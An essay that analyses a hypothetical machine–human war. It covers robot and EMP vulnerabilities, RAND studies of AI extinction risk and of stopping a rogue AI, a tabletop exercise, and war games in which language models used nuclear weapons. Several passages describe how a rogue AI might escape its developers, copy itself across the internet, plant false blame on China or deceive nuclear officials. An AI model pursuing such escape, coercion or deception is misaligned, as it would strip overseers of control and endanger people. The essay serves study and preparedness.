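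According to *Evaluation of 3D Printed Soft Robots in Radiation Environments*, most of the robots at Fukushima got stuck or tangled in debris, and high doses also caused circuit faults. IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog* reports that American PackBot and Warrior robots did remarkably well even after repeated jobs in high radiation. It also reports that a truck drove over a robot's cable and nearly cut it. *Real-Time Avoidance of Ionising Radiation Using Layered Costmaps for Mobile Robots* (West, Wright et al., 2022) notes that most robot failures in disaster response come from collisions, damaged cables or getting stuck, and gives the 120 Gy limit for cameras and lidar.

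Radiation matters much more inside the reactors. In 2017 the plant's owner, TEPCO, sent a cleaning robot into the Unit 2 reactor, and its camera began to fail after two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Fukushima radiation levels are so high*. The Independent's *Experts baffled as robots sent to clean up Fukushima nuclear site* reports that a reading there was 530 Sv an hour and that a Toshiba robot was designed to withstand up to 73 Sv. At that rate, the robot would reach its limit in about eight minutes.

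Cameras have remained a weak point. In September 2024 TEPCO suspended an attempt to collect melted fuel when two cameras stopped working, as Nuclear Engineering International reports. JAEA's *Radiation resistance* explains that in the November 2024 retrieval, radiation built up charge on a camera's circuit board and cut off its images. In laboratory tests, some parts also fell short of their makers' radiation ratings. TEPCO had removed about 0.9 grams of debris by October 2026. It then began a new investigation with a robotic arm, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). People operate the arm from a remote centre (TEPCO, 2026).

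Boston Dynamics claims that its four-legged robot Spot never failed in radiation tests. The testers exposed it to 82 years' worth of the allowable human dose and later to three times that amount. If the allowable dose is the US limit for radiation workers, 50 millisieverts a year, the larger dose was about 12 sieverts, well below the levels at which other robots have failed. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency still lists Spot's radiation resistance as something to investigate.

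Few battlefields would be as radioactive as the inside of a melted reactor, so rubble and damaged cables might stop more robots than radiation would.

### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) that can reach everything in the explosion's line of sight, across thousands of kilometres. Long conductors collect the most energy from the pulse.

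The slow part of a nuclear electromagnetic pulse can last for minutes and creates a weak electric field along the ground. The voltage this induces in a power line is the field multiplied by the line's length, so a field of 10 volts per kilometre induces 1,000 volts in a 100-kilometre line, which drives 200 amperes through a resistance of 5 ohms. Transformers work on alternating current, and this nearly steady extra current can overheat them or make the grid's voltage collapse. The same field induces only a hundredth of a volt in a robot one metre long.

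The fast part of the pulse has a far stronger field, often thousands of volts per metre, but lasts less than a microsecond. A signal can travel at most 300 metres in that time, so a cable tens or hundreds of metres long collects far more energy than a circuit board does, but an even longer cable collects little more. This part of the pulse threatens electronics at the ends of cables.

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead about 400 km above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. In Hawaii, some 1,450 km away, about 300 streetlights went out when fuses blew in their long series circuits, burglar alarms rang, and a telephone link between islands failed. Honolulu's power supply as a whole kept working. Electrons from the explosion stayed trapped in the Earth's magnetic field and ruined several satellites over the following months. In a Soviet test over Kazakhstan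 later that year, the electromagnetic pulse reportedly knocked out a 570-kilometre telephone line.

These tests confirm that long lines are vulnerable, but they provide little evidence about modern computers. Hawaii had short power lines and hardly any microchips in 1962.

In later simulator tests, reported in *Critical National Infrastructures* (2008), a US congressional commission exposed 37 cars built between 1986 and 2002 to increasingly strong electromagnetic pulses, up to about 50 kilovolts per metre (kV/m). None of the cars showed any effect while switched off. While running, three had their engines stop at about 30 kV/m or above, one had dashboard damage, 25 had minor faults such as blinking lights, and eight showed no effect. Of 18 trucks, three stalled while running, and one of those had to be towed to a garage.

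Futurescience's *EMP Effects on Vehicles* objects that the commission stopped testing each vehicle at the first fault because it had to return the borrowed vehicles in good condition. The objection is fair, since the results show when faults begin but not what would destroy a car.

Computer networks fared much worse than cars. The commission cites data in which networks showed the first effects at 4 to 8 kV/m and the first damage at 8 to 16 kV/m. Railway signal controllers began to malfunction at about 1 kV/m. Physics would predict this difference, because networks and signals have long cables, while a car has short wires inside a metal body. However, a metal body does not always protect the electronics inside it. In a Swiss test, pulses of up to 25 kV/m repeatedly burnt out control electronics deep inside an 80-ton locomotive.

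An unplugged robot is more like a car than a network, so it might survive an electromagnetic pulse that disables the data centre controlling it. A robot on a charger would be in more danger because the cable connects it to the grid.

Experts disagree most about the grid, especially protective relays, which disconnect a line when they detect a fault. The congressional commission found that relays malfunctioned or broke when it injected 3 to 5 kilovolts. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, found them less sensitive. OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) accepts that some of EPRI's results agree with studies supported by a US defence agency, but points out that they conflict with the commission's. A review of EPRI's work by the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group under the US Air Force (EDTF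 2019), argues that EPRI hadn't analysed how common each relay model was in the US grid, and hadn't adequately assessed how relays respond from the start of the fast pulse to the end of the slow one. It concludes that EPRI may have greatly underestimated the losses and calls for more tests.

Both sides of the dispute give reasons to expect some damage, and even the critics think EPRI's tests support protecting the grid. They disagree about how many relays would fail, which affects how long a blackout would last. Stuckenberg, Woolsey and DeMaio concede in *Electromagnetic Defense Task Force (EDTF) 2.0 2019 Report* (2019) that there is little consensus on the extent of the damage. Researchers are still testing individual parts. In *EMP Testing of NAE Magnetic Motor Starters*, for example, Bowman, Baca and colleagues looked for the pulse levels that disrupt or damage one kind of power-station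 component.

### Chemical agents and disease

Machines' clearest physical advantage is their immunity to disease and to most chemical agents. Enough bullets, blast or radiation will destroy a robot as well as a person, but no amount of a virus will damage a circuit. Nerve agents block an enzyme that people need to control their muscles, including those used for breathing, and robots have no such enzyme. A few toxic chemicals can corrode metal or seals, but more slowly than they harm people.

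People can protect themselves with masks, suits, vaccines and medicines. These take time to make and distribute, and a soldier in a protective suit gets hot, tires quickly and can't easily eat or drink. An infected soldier can also infect family and the workers who supply the army. A machine side could keep fighting in the same area without any of these precautions, and people could not harm it with the same weapons. The advantage is much smaller while machines still need human workers, since an epidemic that killed power engineers and chip makers would also shut down data centres.

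Machines can also suffer something like an epidemic if many of them run the same software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. Robots with identical software could all fail in the same way. One correct update could also repair them all, whereas doctors have to treat patients one at a time.

### Electricity, cooling and radio links

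People can live for weeks without food and for a few days without water, but a server stops as soon as it loses power. Data centres have batteries and diesel generators, but the batteries usually last only minutes, and the generators need regular fuel deliveries in a long blackout.

Cooling is another weak point. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts and turns nearly all of it into heat, so a site with 100,000 of them gives off up to 70 megawatts. If the pumps or fans stop, the chips have to shut down within minutes to avoid damage. At Epoch AI's rate of 15 AI workers per chip, one cooling failure there would stop 1.5 million workers, while a broken pump could not disable a human army of that size.

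Communications are a weakness for any robot whose AI runs somewhere else. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If an operator is 10 km from a robot and an enemy transmitter of the same power is 1 km away, the enemy's signal is 100 times stronger when it reaches the robot and can drown out the operator's commands. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency make jamming harder. A cable avoids it, but cables snag easily, as they did at Fukushima. Jamming also blocks soldiers' radios, but a soldier can carry on with the last order or send someone with a message.

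A robot with all its AI on board doesn't need the link, but the computer uses the robot's battery. A battery that stores 2 kilowatt-hours could run one H100 at full power for less than three hours, even if the robot never moved. A smaller AI model would use less power but would probably make worse decisions.

Putting the computer in the robot also exposes the computer to radiation. For nuclear robots, Kawatsuma advises moving sensitive chips to places where the dose is lower, as Zhang and colleagues did with the arm's control box. A robot designed that way depends on its connection to those chips. The machine side would have to choose between robots that are harder to jam and robots that last longer in radiation, or build both.

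### When food or electricity runs short

Nuclear weapons could also harm people far from any explosion. If burning cities sent enough smoke into the upper atmosphere, it would block sunlight for years, and harvests would fail across much of the world. Scientists disagree about how much smoke would rise that high. Machines don't eat, so this "nuclear winter" would hurt them mainly by reducing the output of solar panels and killing human workers they still needed.

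The collapse of the power grid would harm both sides. The congressional commission noted that city shops typically stock only several days' food, and that few petrol stations have generators to run their pumps. People would soon go hungry because trucks couldn't refuel. Data centres would face the same fuel shortage when their generators ran low. The machines would lose computing power first, within days or even minutes, but people would suffer far more deaths if the blackout lasted for months.

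*Electromagnetic Defense Task Force (EDTF) 2018 Report* (Stuckenberg, Woolsey and DeMaio, 2018) says that a grid disabled by EMP would probably stay down for weeks to months, and that some nuclear power stations would have only about 16 hours of battery power to cool their reactors. In the report's worst case, all the reactors in the affected region would be at risk at once. Any radiation leak would harm people at doses that robots could tolerate. These estimates rest partly on workshops and war games, so they are more useful as a list of what could go wrong than as a forecast.

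### Hardening, spare parts and dispersal

Most of these tests expose a single arm, chip or car that had not been hardened for war. But Mobility Engineering's *Friendly Electromagnetic Pulse Improves Survival for Electronics* reports that US military equipment is designed to resist various levels of EMP, and that Sandia National Laboratories uses a simulator to test whether the designs work. Robots built for the army might therefore withstand EMP better than the commission's cars.

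AI chips are more difficult to harden against radiation. West and colleagues report that hardened parts can cost 1,000 times as much as ordinary ones and may be too slow for modern AI. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) adds that hardened parts are several generations behind, and rules them out for affordable AI in orbit. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends hardening only the most important functions and protecting the rest with backups and error checks. A robot could likewise use a slow, hardened chip to control its brakes and balance, and ordinary chips to plan its route. Lead or tungsten shielding also helps, but it is heavy and can't cover a camera lens.

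Spare parts may matter as much as hardening. The commission found so few spare computers for modern locomotives that replacing damaged ones after an EMP could take months. Zhang and colleagues argue that at some radioactive sites the cheapest solution is to use standard parts and plan to replace them. The machine side could do the same if it had a safe supply of parts and a way to install them. It could also keep reserve robots switched off and unplugged, since no parked car in the commission's tests showed any effect.

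Spreading computers over many sites protects them well against bombs but less well against EMP, because one pulse can cover a continent. Some scenario studies therefore consider whether EMP could stop a rogue AI.

An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) would also harm people, because their armies and economies run on electronics. The commission expected oil pipelines to shut down if they lost their control systems, since the companies no longer have enough staff to run them by hand. Gas pipelines could probably keep operating mechanically until crews arrived, and the oldest locomotives, about a fifth of the US fleet at the time, had no critical electronics to lose. Companies lose these backups as they replace old equipment. After an EMP, soldiers would struggle to get food and ammunition but could still fight with rifles and paper maps, while a robot with burnt-out circuits could do nothing until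 someone repaired it.

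## What scenario studies conclude about weapons of mass destruction

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published two studies of AI and weapons of mass destruction in 2025. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, examines whether an AI could kill every human being. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (November), by Vermeer, examines whether people could stop an AI that had spread around the world, with nuclear weapons if necessary.

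### Whether an AI could kill everyone

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes how a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for a convincing scenario, since a single one would disprove the hypothesis. They considered only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone and set aside whether it would want to.

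In this kind of study, finding a scenario would prove more than failing to find one, because researchers may not think of every method. The team examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate), and somebody else might think of a fourth.

| Case | Could an AI cause extinction this way? |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The team found no plausible way |
| Pathogens | The team couldn't tell how likely it was, and couldn't rule it out |
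| Geoengineering | Extinction is possible, but it is unclear what AI would contribute |

The finding on nuclear weapons applies even to an AI that could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer argues that people are too dispersed for the explosions to reach everyone, and that there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. Burning the places with the most combustible material would still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Machines that were only as well armed as their opponents would have just part of this arsenal.

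Vermeer's article in Scientific American is somewhat more alarming about pathogens than the study. Vermeer writes that the team considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but the study concludes that the team could not determine whether the scenario "presents a likely extinction risk for humanity" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

Geoengineering came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet much more strongly than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to hide all that production from international monitoring. The gases would also act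 slowly, and people who discovered the factories could bomb them. A reckless government could attempt the same thing without AI.

The three conclusions probably understate the combined danger. According to The Sociable, the team acknowledged that an attacker might use several methods together, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next.

### How much less it takes to win a war

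Driving humans extinct is much harder than defeating them militarily. Vermeer calculates that a disease killing 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Humanity would have survived, but without armies, governments or power grids, and any war with machines would have ended long before deaths reached that level.

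The main criticism in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), by the Existential Risk Observatory, is that an attacker can end a country's resistance by killing a small share of its people. For example, the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of the country's 9 million inhabitants, or about 0.01 per cent.

The general point is correct, but that percentage is a poor guide to how many of its people a country will lose before it surrenders. German bombing in 1940 and 1941 killed about 43,000 civilians in Britain, roughly 0.09 per cent of the population, and Britain fought on. The German army was already inside the Netherlands, while the sea kept it out of Britain. Japan lost about 4 per cent of its people, which is still nowhere near extinction, before it surrendered in 1945 after two atomic bombs and a Soviet attack. The share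 of people who die before a country gives up can therefore vary by a factor of several hundred, depending on whether the country can still defend itself and what it expects from the victor.

Nuclear planners have never needed the ability to cause human extinction in order to deter an attack. In the late 1960s Robert McNamara, as US defence secretary, thought it would be enough to be able to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. A machine side with a few hundred usable warheads could make a comparable threat against many countries. A government deciding whether to give in would take little comfort from knowing that people would survive somewhere. If people had as many warheads, they could threaten the machines' hardware in return.

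In Scientific American, Vermeer lists four things an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity. It would have to adopt extinction as its goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and keep running without human support. The team concluded that an attempt at extinction would fail if any of the four were missing. For a machine side that only wanted people to surrender, the list is shorter:

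| Requirement | To kill everyone | To force a surrender |
|---|---|---|
| The goal of extinction | Yes | No, wanting control is enough |
| Control of physical systems | Yes | Yes, but only enough to make a threat credible |
| Human helpers and secrecy | Yes | While preparing, but the threat itself must be visible |
| Running without people | Yes | No, if the defeated people keep working |

If both sides have the same weapons, the machines already have much of the physical control they need. Getting people to surrender might be harder. When the Dutch surrendered in 1940, they expected most of their population to survive the occupation. Machines that wanted human extinction would have to hide this until people had disarmed, because otherwise people would have no reason to surrender.

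The team doubts extinction because people are too numerous and widely scattered for any weapon to reach them all. If that is right, some people could go on cutting power lines and ambushing repair robots after their governments had surrendered. A machine side that wanted to keep its factories without further attacks would then have a reason to offer terms that most people could accept.

### Whether machines' need for people would prevent an attack

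Like Samuel Butler, the RAND team thought machines' dependence on people would matter. In the pathogen case, it expected that "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down" as people died. This dependence looks like strong protection, at least against extermination.

The Existential Risk Observatory argues that an AI's need for human workers would delay extinction but not prevent it. Once an AI is in control, it can cause extinction by any means and over any timespan. It could take power while it still needed human workers, have them build the robots that would replace them, and kill them later.

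How much protection the delay offers depends on how long it lasts and how long an AI can wait before people replace it or switch it off. If the probability of that happening is q each year, the AI's chance of lasting T years is (1 − q)ᵀ. If q is 5 per cent, an AI has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting 10 years, by which time Cotra thinks machines will more likely than not be able to do without people. Lee's median estimate for when machines will reach that point is 50 years, and the AI has only about an 8 per cent chance of lasting that long. If q is 50 per cent, which may be closer to how fast companies replace their models now, the chance of lasting even 10 years is about 0.1 per cent.

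An AI could ignore these odds if its successors had the same goals, because they could finish what it had started, but it may have no way to ensure that they do. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, describes a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, that considers designing a successor. To preserve its goals, the AI would have to secretly solve the same problem that its developers failed to solve. If that is too difficult, it may decide to flee its developers' control instead.

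An AI's dependence on people gives real protection if the AI expects its makers to replace it before machines can manage alone. It gives much less protection against a stable group of machines that can wait until they no longer need people. It works only if the AI understands what keeps it running and cares about staying in operation. A faulty weapons controller might start a war that destroyed its own electricity supply, although it would then be unlikely to carry out the long follow-up needed to cause human extinction.

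The need for workers protects lives better than it protects freedom, as Butler's comparison with horses and dogs suggests.

### The other objections to the extinction study

The Existential Risk Observatory also objects that the RAND team gives no reason why a future AI would restrict itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. Nobody can list what something much smarter than people might invent, so studying three known dangers can't show that people are safe. This is a good reply to anyone who uses the study to dismiss the risk from superintelligence, but it has less force in a war where both sides have the same weapons, because the machines have no unknown ones to use.

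The Observatory's argument about persuasion also applies to human-level machines. Like Karnofsky, the Observatory thinks an AI might recruit people for physical work, perhaps paying them with money stolen from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges, and might spread stories that lead people not to resist. Vermeer counts persuasion among the four requirements, so the two sides disagree mostly about how hard persuasion would be. People already recruit others online for fraud and sabotage, which suggests that small jobs would be easy to fill. Keeping thousands of recruits quiet while they built a chemical industry would be much harder.

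One reader answered the criticism by saying that RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction, and that talk of losing control moves the goalposts. This is fair to the study, whose title is about extinction. But Vermeer also uses the study to argue in Scientific American against shutting down AI development as a precaution, because people value the benefits and extinction is highly uncertain. A government weighing that choice would also care about conquest, coercion and the deaths of a billion people, which the study's test of extinction leaves out. The critics point out that the RAND team itself saw a serious risk that an AI could cause nuclear war, either by deceiving the officials who can order a launch or by gaining unauthorised control of nuclear systems.

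### Three ways to stop an AI that has spread worldwide

In his study of countermeasures, Vermeer assumes that prevention has failed and that a rogue AI has spread or is about to spread across the world. A rogue AI is one that acts outside human control in ways its developers didn't intend. In this scenario it threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government, and it may be able to function without human maintainers. He looks for responses that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice.

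| Option | Expected effect on the AI | Damage to people | Why Vermeer finds it unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude EMP | Damages electronics and power supplies | Blackouts, lost communications, possible nuclear retaliation | Unknown effect, limited coverage, and shielded machines may survive |
| Global internet shutdown | Slows copying and coordination | Disrupts finance, public safety, industry and armies | Too many alternative routes, and it leaves the AI running |
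| Specialised AI tools | Take computing power from the rogue AI or delete it | Probably less, unless people lose control of the tools | Nobody has built them, and they might lose |

Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much damage a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse would do to real equipment without causing one. Buildings weaken the pulse, and a building with metal walls and no windows reduces the field inside about tenfold. Large data centres may be among the better-protected buildings, though cutting off their electricity could still stop them.

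The strongest part of each electromagnetic pulse also covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so exposing a tenth of the world's land, some 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 nuclear explosions. These would look to other nuclear powers like the start of a nuclear attack on them, and they might retaliate before anyone had convinced them that the target was an AI.

Vermeer's most important condition is that an EMP must do more harm to the AI's efforts than to people's ability to fight it. Lanchester's square law shows how easily this condition could fail. In the earlier example, a thousand soldiers with a strength of 10,000 narrowly beat 700 machines. Suppose a pulse disables a fifth of the machines. The remaining 560 have a strength of 0.02 × 560² = 6,272. If the loss of radios, fuel and ammunition deliveries also makes each soldier 40 per cent less effective, the soldiers'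 strength drops to 6,000 and they lose, even though the pulse hurt none of them.

Vermeer thinks that if people know which buildings the AI is using, cutting the power to that site or region would be better than using an electromagnetic pulse (EMP). An EMP would make sense only if nobody could find the machines, and then it would be hard to tell whether it had worked.

A rogue AI might use the internet to copy itself and coordinate the copies. People could try to shut the internet down by disabling the systems that route traffic between networks, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, or the physical connections. Vermeer finds obstacles to all three. Thousands of organisations in many countries control the routing. The directory exists mainly because people find names easier to remember than numbers, so a capable AI might do without it. The physical connections include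 more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private lines.

Even a partial internet shutdown might slow the AI's spread. A one-terabyte model takes about 2.2 hours to copy at a gigabit per second, and more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. But an order to an existing copy may need only a few kilobytes, which either connection can carry almost instantly. A slow internet would therefore hinder the AI much more in making new copies than in commanding existing ones.

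An internet shutdown could contain a rogue AI for a time, but Vermeer stresses that it wouldn't eradicate it. People would lose services they use for payments, traffic control, industry and the military, and they would have to organise the removal of the AI's surviving copies without the internet.

Vermeer discusses two kinds of narrow AI that people might release against a rogue one. One, which his RAND colleague Edward Geist calls "digital vermin", would spread through computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. The other, a "hunter/killer AI", would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Neither exists, and both would need to break into computers as skilfully as their target does.

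The hunter may be too slow or too limited to win if people restrict it tightly, but giving it as much independence as the rogue AI has may leave them with two rogue AIs. A built-in off-switch would help people recover afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

People would have one large advantage, because they could run the hunter AI in whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal computing power from scattered machines. This could be decisive if the two AIs were roughly equal in ability, since people could run many more copies of theirs, but it might not be enough against a superintelligence. Vermeer considers AI tools highly speculative, but more likely to work than the other options.

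He suggests using the options in layers, with AI tools first, an internet shutdown to prevent the rogue AI from spreading again, and EMP as the last resort. Each layer could undermine the one before it. A hunter AI can't follow its target across a network that people have switched off, and an EMP might destroy the data centres the hunter runs on.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

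In these studies, no weapon lets machines easily kill everyone or lets people easily delete an AI that is everywhere. But the studies define success very strictly in both cases, and a lower standard would give both sides more options. Machines could win by coercion, and people could win by confining a rogue AI to a few places and destroying enough of its hardware, even if a copy survived on a disk somewhere.

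The two studies also consider different opponents. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon treat the ability to operate without people as something an AI would still have to acquire, whereas Vermeer's later study assumes that a rogue AI might already have it. Their results therefore can't be combined to predict a stalemate in a single war. Machines that still depended on people could not finish off humanity and would be far easier to stop, because people could refuse to supply or repair them. Machines that no longer needed people would be better able to finish off humanity and harder to stop.

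Vermeer considers only responses that the United States could carry out alone and quickly, which excludes many of the more practical ones. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres or separating networks, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. He also leaves out conventional strikes on power and computing sites, because they would be hard to carry out worldwide. If governments had agreed on a plan beforehand, each could disconnect the sites on its own territory, with much less damage than an EMP. He recommends this kind of preparation, and RAND published a separate report on it, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025).

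Whether local measures would be enough depends on how widely an AI can spread. In the Vox article *How to kill a rogue AI*, Keating (2026) points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, so shutting down one would not stop them. But five companies hold most AI chips, and turning off their servers would be much easier than shutting down the internet. Such a shutdown becomes harder as equally capable models fit on cheaper hardware, or if machines build their own sites.

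People could also make power grids and other infrastructure harder to attack before any war begins. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a reply to a different RAND paper, notes that defences able to stop a hostile superintelligence would also stop a rogue state or company that used AI to seize power. This is a considerable advantage over an EMP, which is useful only after a disaster and would cause another.

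These assumptions describe a more dangerous AI than any known today. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. AI companies are already building kill switches, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

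The less drastic measures also work only if people notice the problem early. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of US congressman Ted Lieu, the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 operated unchecked on the internet for four days. An AI with a gigabit connection could send out more than forty one-terabyte copies of itself in that time, one after another, if it had found servers able to run them.

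## How people and AI models decide in simulated crises

People can act early against a rogue AI only if they realise an AI is attacking them. No government has faced this problem in a war, so the evidence comes from exercises in which officials and researchers respond to an invented crisis. Other researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries, many of them nuclear-armed, and recorded what the models did.

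### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. RAND designed the exercise to take two hours, with ten to sixteen players and no preparation. Across the four runs there were 50 players, of whom seven were current or former US government principals, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the department heads who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

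In turn one, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In turn two, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it. The agents have spread around the world and started to take over factories. They don't communicate with people, and nobody knows their goals.

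The players' advice in turn one depended mostly on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

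The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess about the attacker would be hard to reverse. The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications, isolating possibly compromised data centres, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. They also said they would lean towards more aggressive action if they couldn't rule out further attacks.

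In turn two, many players thought existing capabilities were inadequate and an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. They wanted to shut down infected machines, but didn't know which ones were most at risk or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown with all the companies involved, some of them abroad. An off-switch might also fail on a machine the AI already controlled, so some players suggested building switches into the hardware. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

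One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks people needed to organise any of this. All four groups wanted China's cooperation and wanted a private channel set up in advance to ask for it. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players would have encouraged civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would smash equipment needed for the recovery.

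### How false blame could help the machines

A machine side that shifted the blame to China could get its opponents to fight each other. How much evidence people should demand before accepting such an accusation depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that confronting an innocent China does 9 units of harm, because it starts a needless war and loses a partner, while cooperating with a guilty China does 3. If p is the probability that China is guilty, the expected harm is 9(1 − p) from confrontation and 3p from cooperation. Confrontation is better only if p is above 75 per cent.

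Suppose investigators think China and a rogue AI are equally likely to be behind an attack. They find a trace in the code that China would leave in 80 per cent of its attacks and an AI in only 20 per cent. The probability that China is guilty rises to 80 per cent, which is enough to justify confrontation. But if the machines have secretly learned to plant the trace in 80 per cent of their own attacks, finding it leaves the probability at 50 per cent, and people who don't know about the forgery will confront China anyway.

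Governments could protect themselves by comparing damage. If the same attack had also crippled Chinese power stations, an accusation against China would be harder to believe. This is a good argument for the private channel the players wanted, although each government would have to trust that the other wasn't inventing its losses.

Anonymity also limits the machines. They can use it to weaken people or gain time, but they can't get a concession without saying who is asking for it. Once they make a demand, rival governments have a reason to work together.

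### What a discussion exercise cannot measure

The exercise is good evidence of which questions officials would ask first, but it can't show whether any of their plans would work. RAND wrote the scenario in advance, and nobody played the machines or tried to get around the players' defences. The players also learned in turn two who was responsible, while a real government might have to act for months without knowing.

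The players judged existing capabilities insufficient for a scenario in which the AI had already spread everywhere. Their opinion is most useful on matters that officials know from their own work, such as the lack of a plan for shutting down infected systems. It is less useful for estimating how capable a rogue AI would be, because that was part of the scenario they were given.

The players could also ask for backup systems, secure radios and off-switches without paying for them or choosing between them. They didn't have to answer to voters or go without sleep for a week. RAND had invited many of them because they worked on AI or were interested in it, so they may have taken the idea of a rogue AI more seriously than an ordinary cabinet would. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario between runs, and their findings come from notes on the discussions. Four such runs can't show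 how often officials would choose to confront China.

In future runs, RAND may give players a way to trace the attack quickly, or better protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the first four could show whether either change affects what people decide.

### Language models in charge of nations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had the same language model run all eight imaginary nations in a game of 14 turns, each representing a day. Each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions, which ranged from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and didn't mention that this was a simulation. They ran ten games with each of five models from 2023 in each of three situations (a neutral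 start, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack), for a total of 150 games.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in 0.13 to 0.21 per cent of their actions. Such per-action rates can make a model look much safer than it is, because eight nations took hundreds of actions in a game. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear attacks per game even from the neutral start.

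The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, used nuclear weapons in about 7 per cent of its actions, or roughly 20 times per game. It was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that rewards a model for answers people prefer, including less harmful ones. Its stated reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." The contrast with GPT-4 suggests that this training makes a large difference, but the training also teaches a model to follow instructions, so the difference may not be due only to safety training.

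All five models tended to build up their armed forces, even though the rules rewarded disarmament with political benefits. Rivera and colleagues think the models treated military spending as a source of security. The buildup resembles the action and reaction in Richardson's arms-race equations, and it happened between copies of the same model. No model significantly reduced its escalation as the games went on.

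### How the models compare with human experts

Rivera and colleagues' study had no human players. The researchers mention other studies in which people playing similar games were more cautious, but different rules could explain some of the gap. A fairer test gives people and models the same game, as Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) did in *Human vs. Machine*.

The 214 national security experts played in 48 teams and advised the US president during a crisis near Taiwan, in which many small boats from China's maritime militia were close to an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. In the first move, the teams decided when the American crews could fire and how they could use a new AI weapon. In the second, the weapon had malfunctioned and killed members of the Chinese militia, and the teams recommended what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by writing out the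 discussions of imaginary six-person teams, with 80 games for each set-up.

The experts and the models chose from 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the most recent model was the least similar to the experts. The options included conventional strikes and an invasion but apparently no nuclear attack, so the study doesn't provide a human rate of nuclear use to compare with the models' rates.

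In the first move, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets. After a cautious first move, 65 per cent of the human teams acted aggressively in the second, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. The human figure has a margin of error of about 15 points, so only the gaps with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o suggest a difference, and only weakly.

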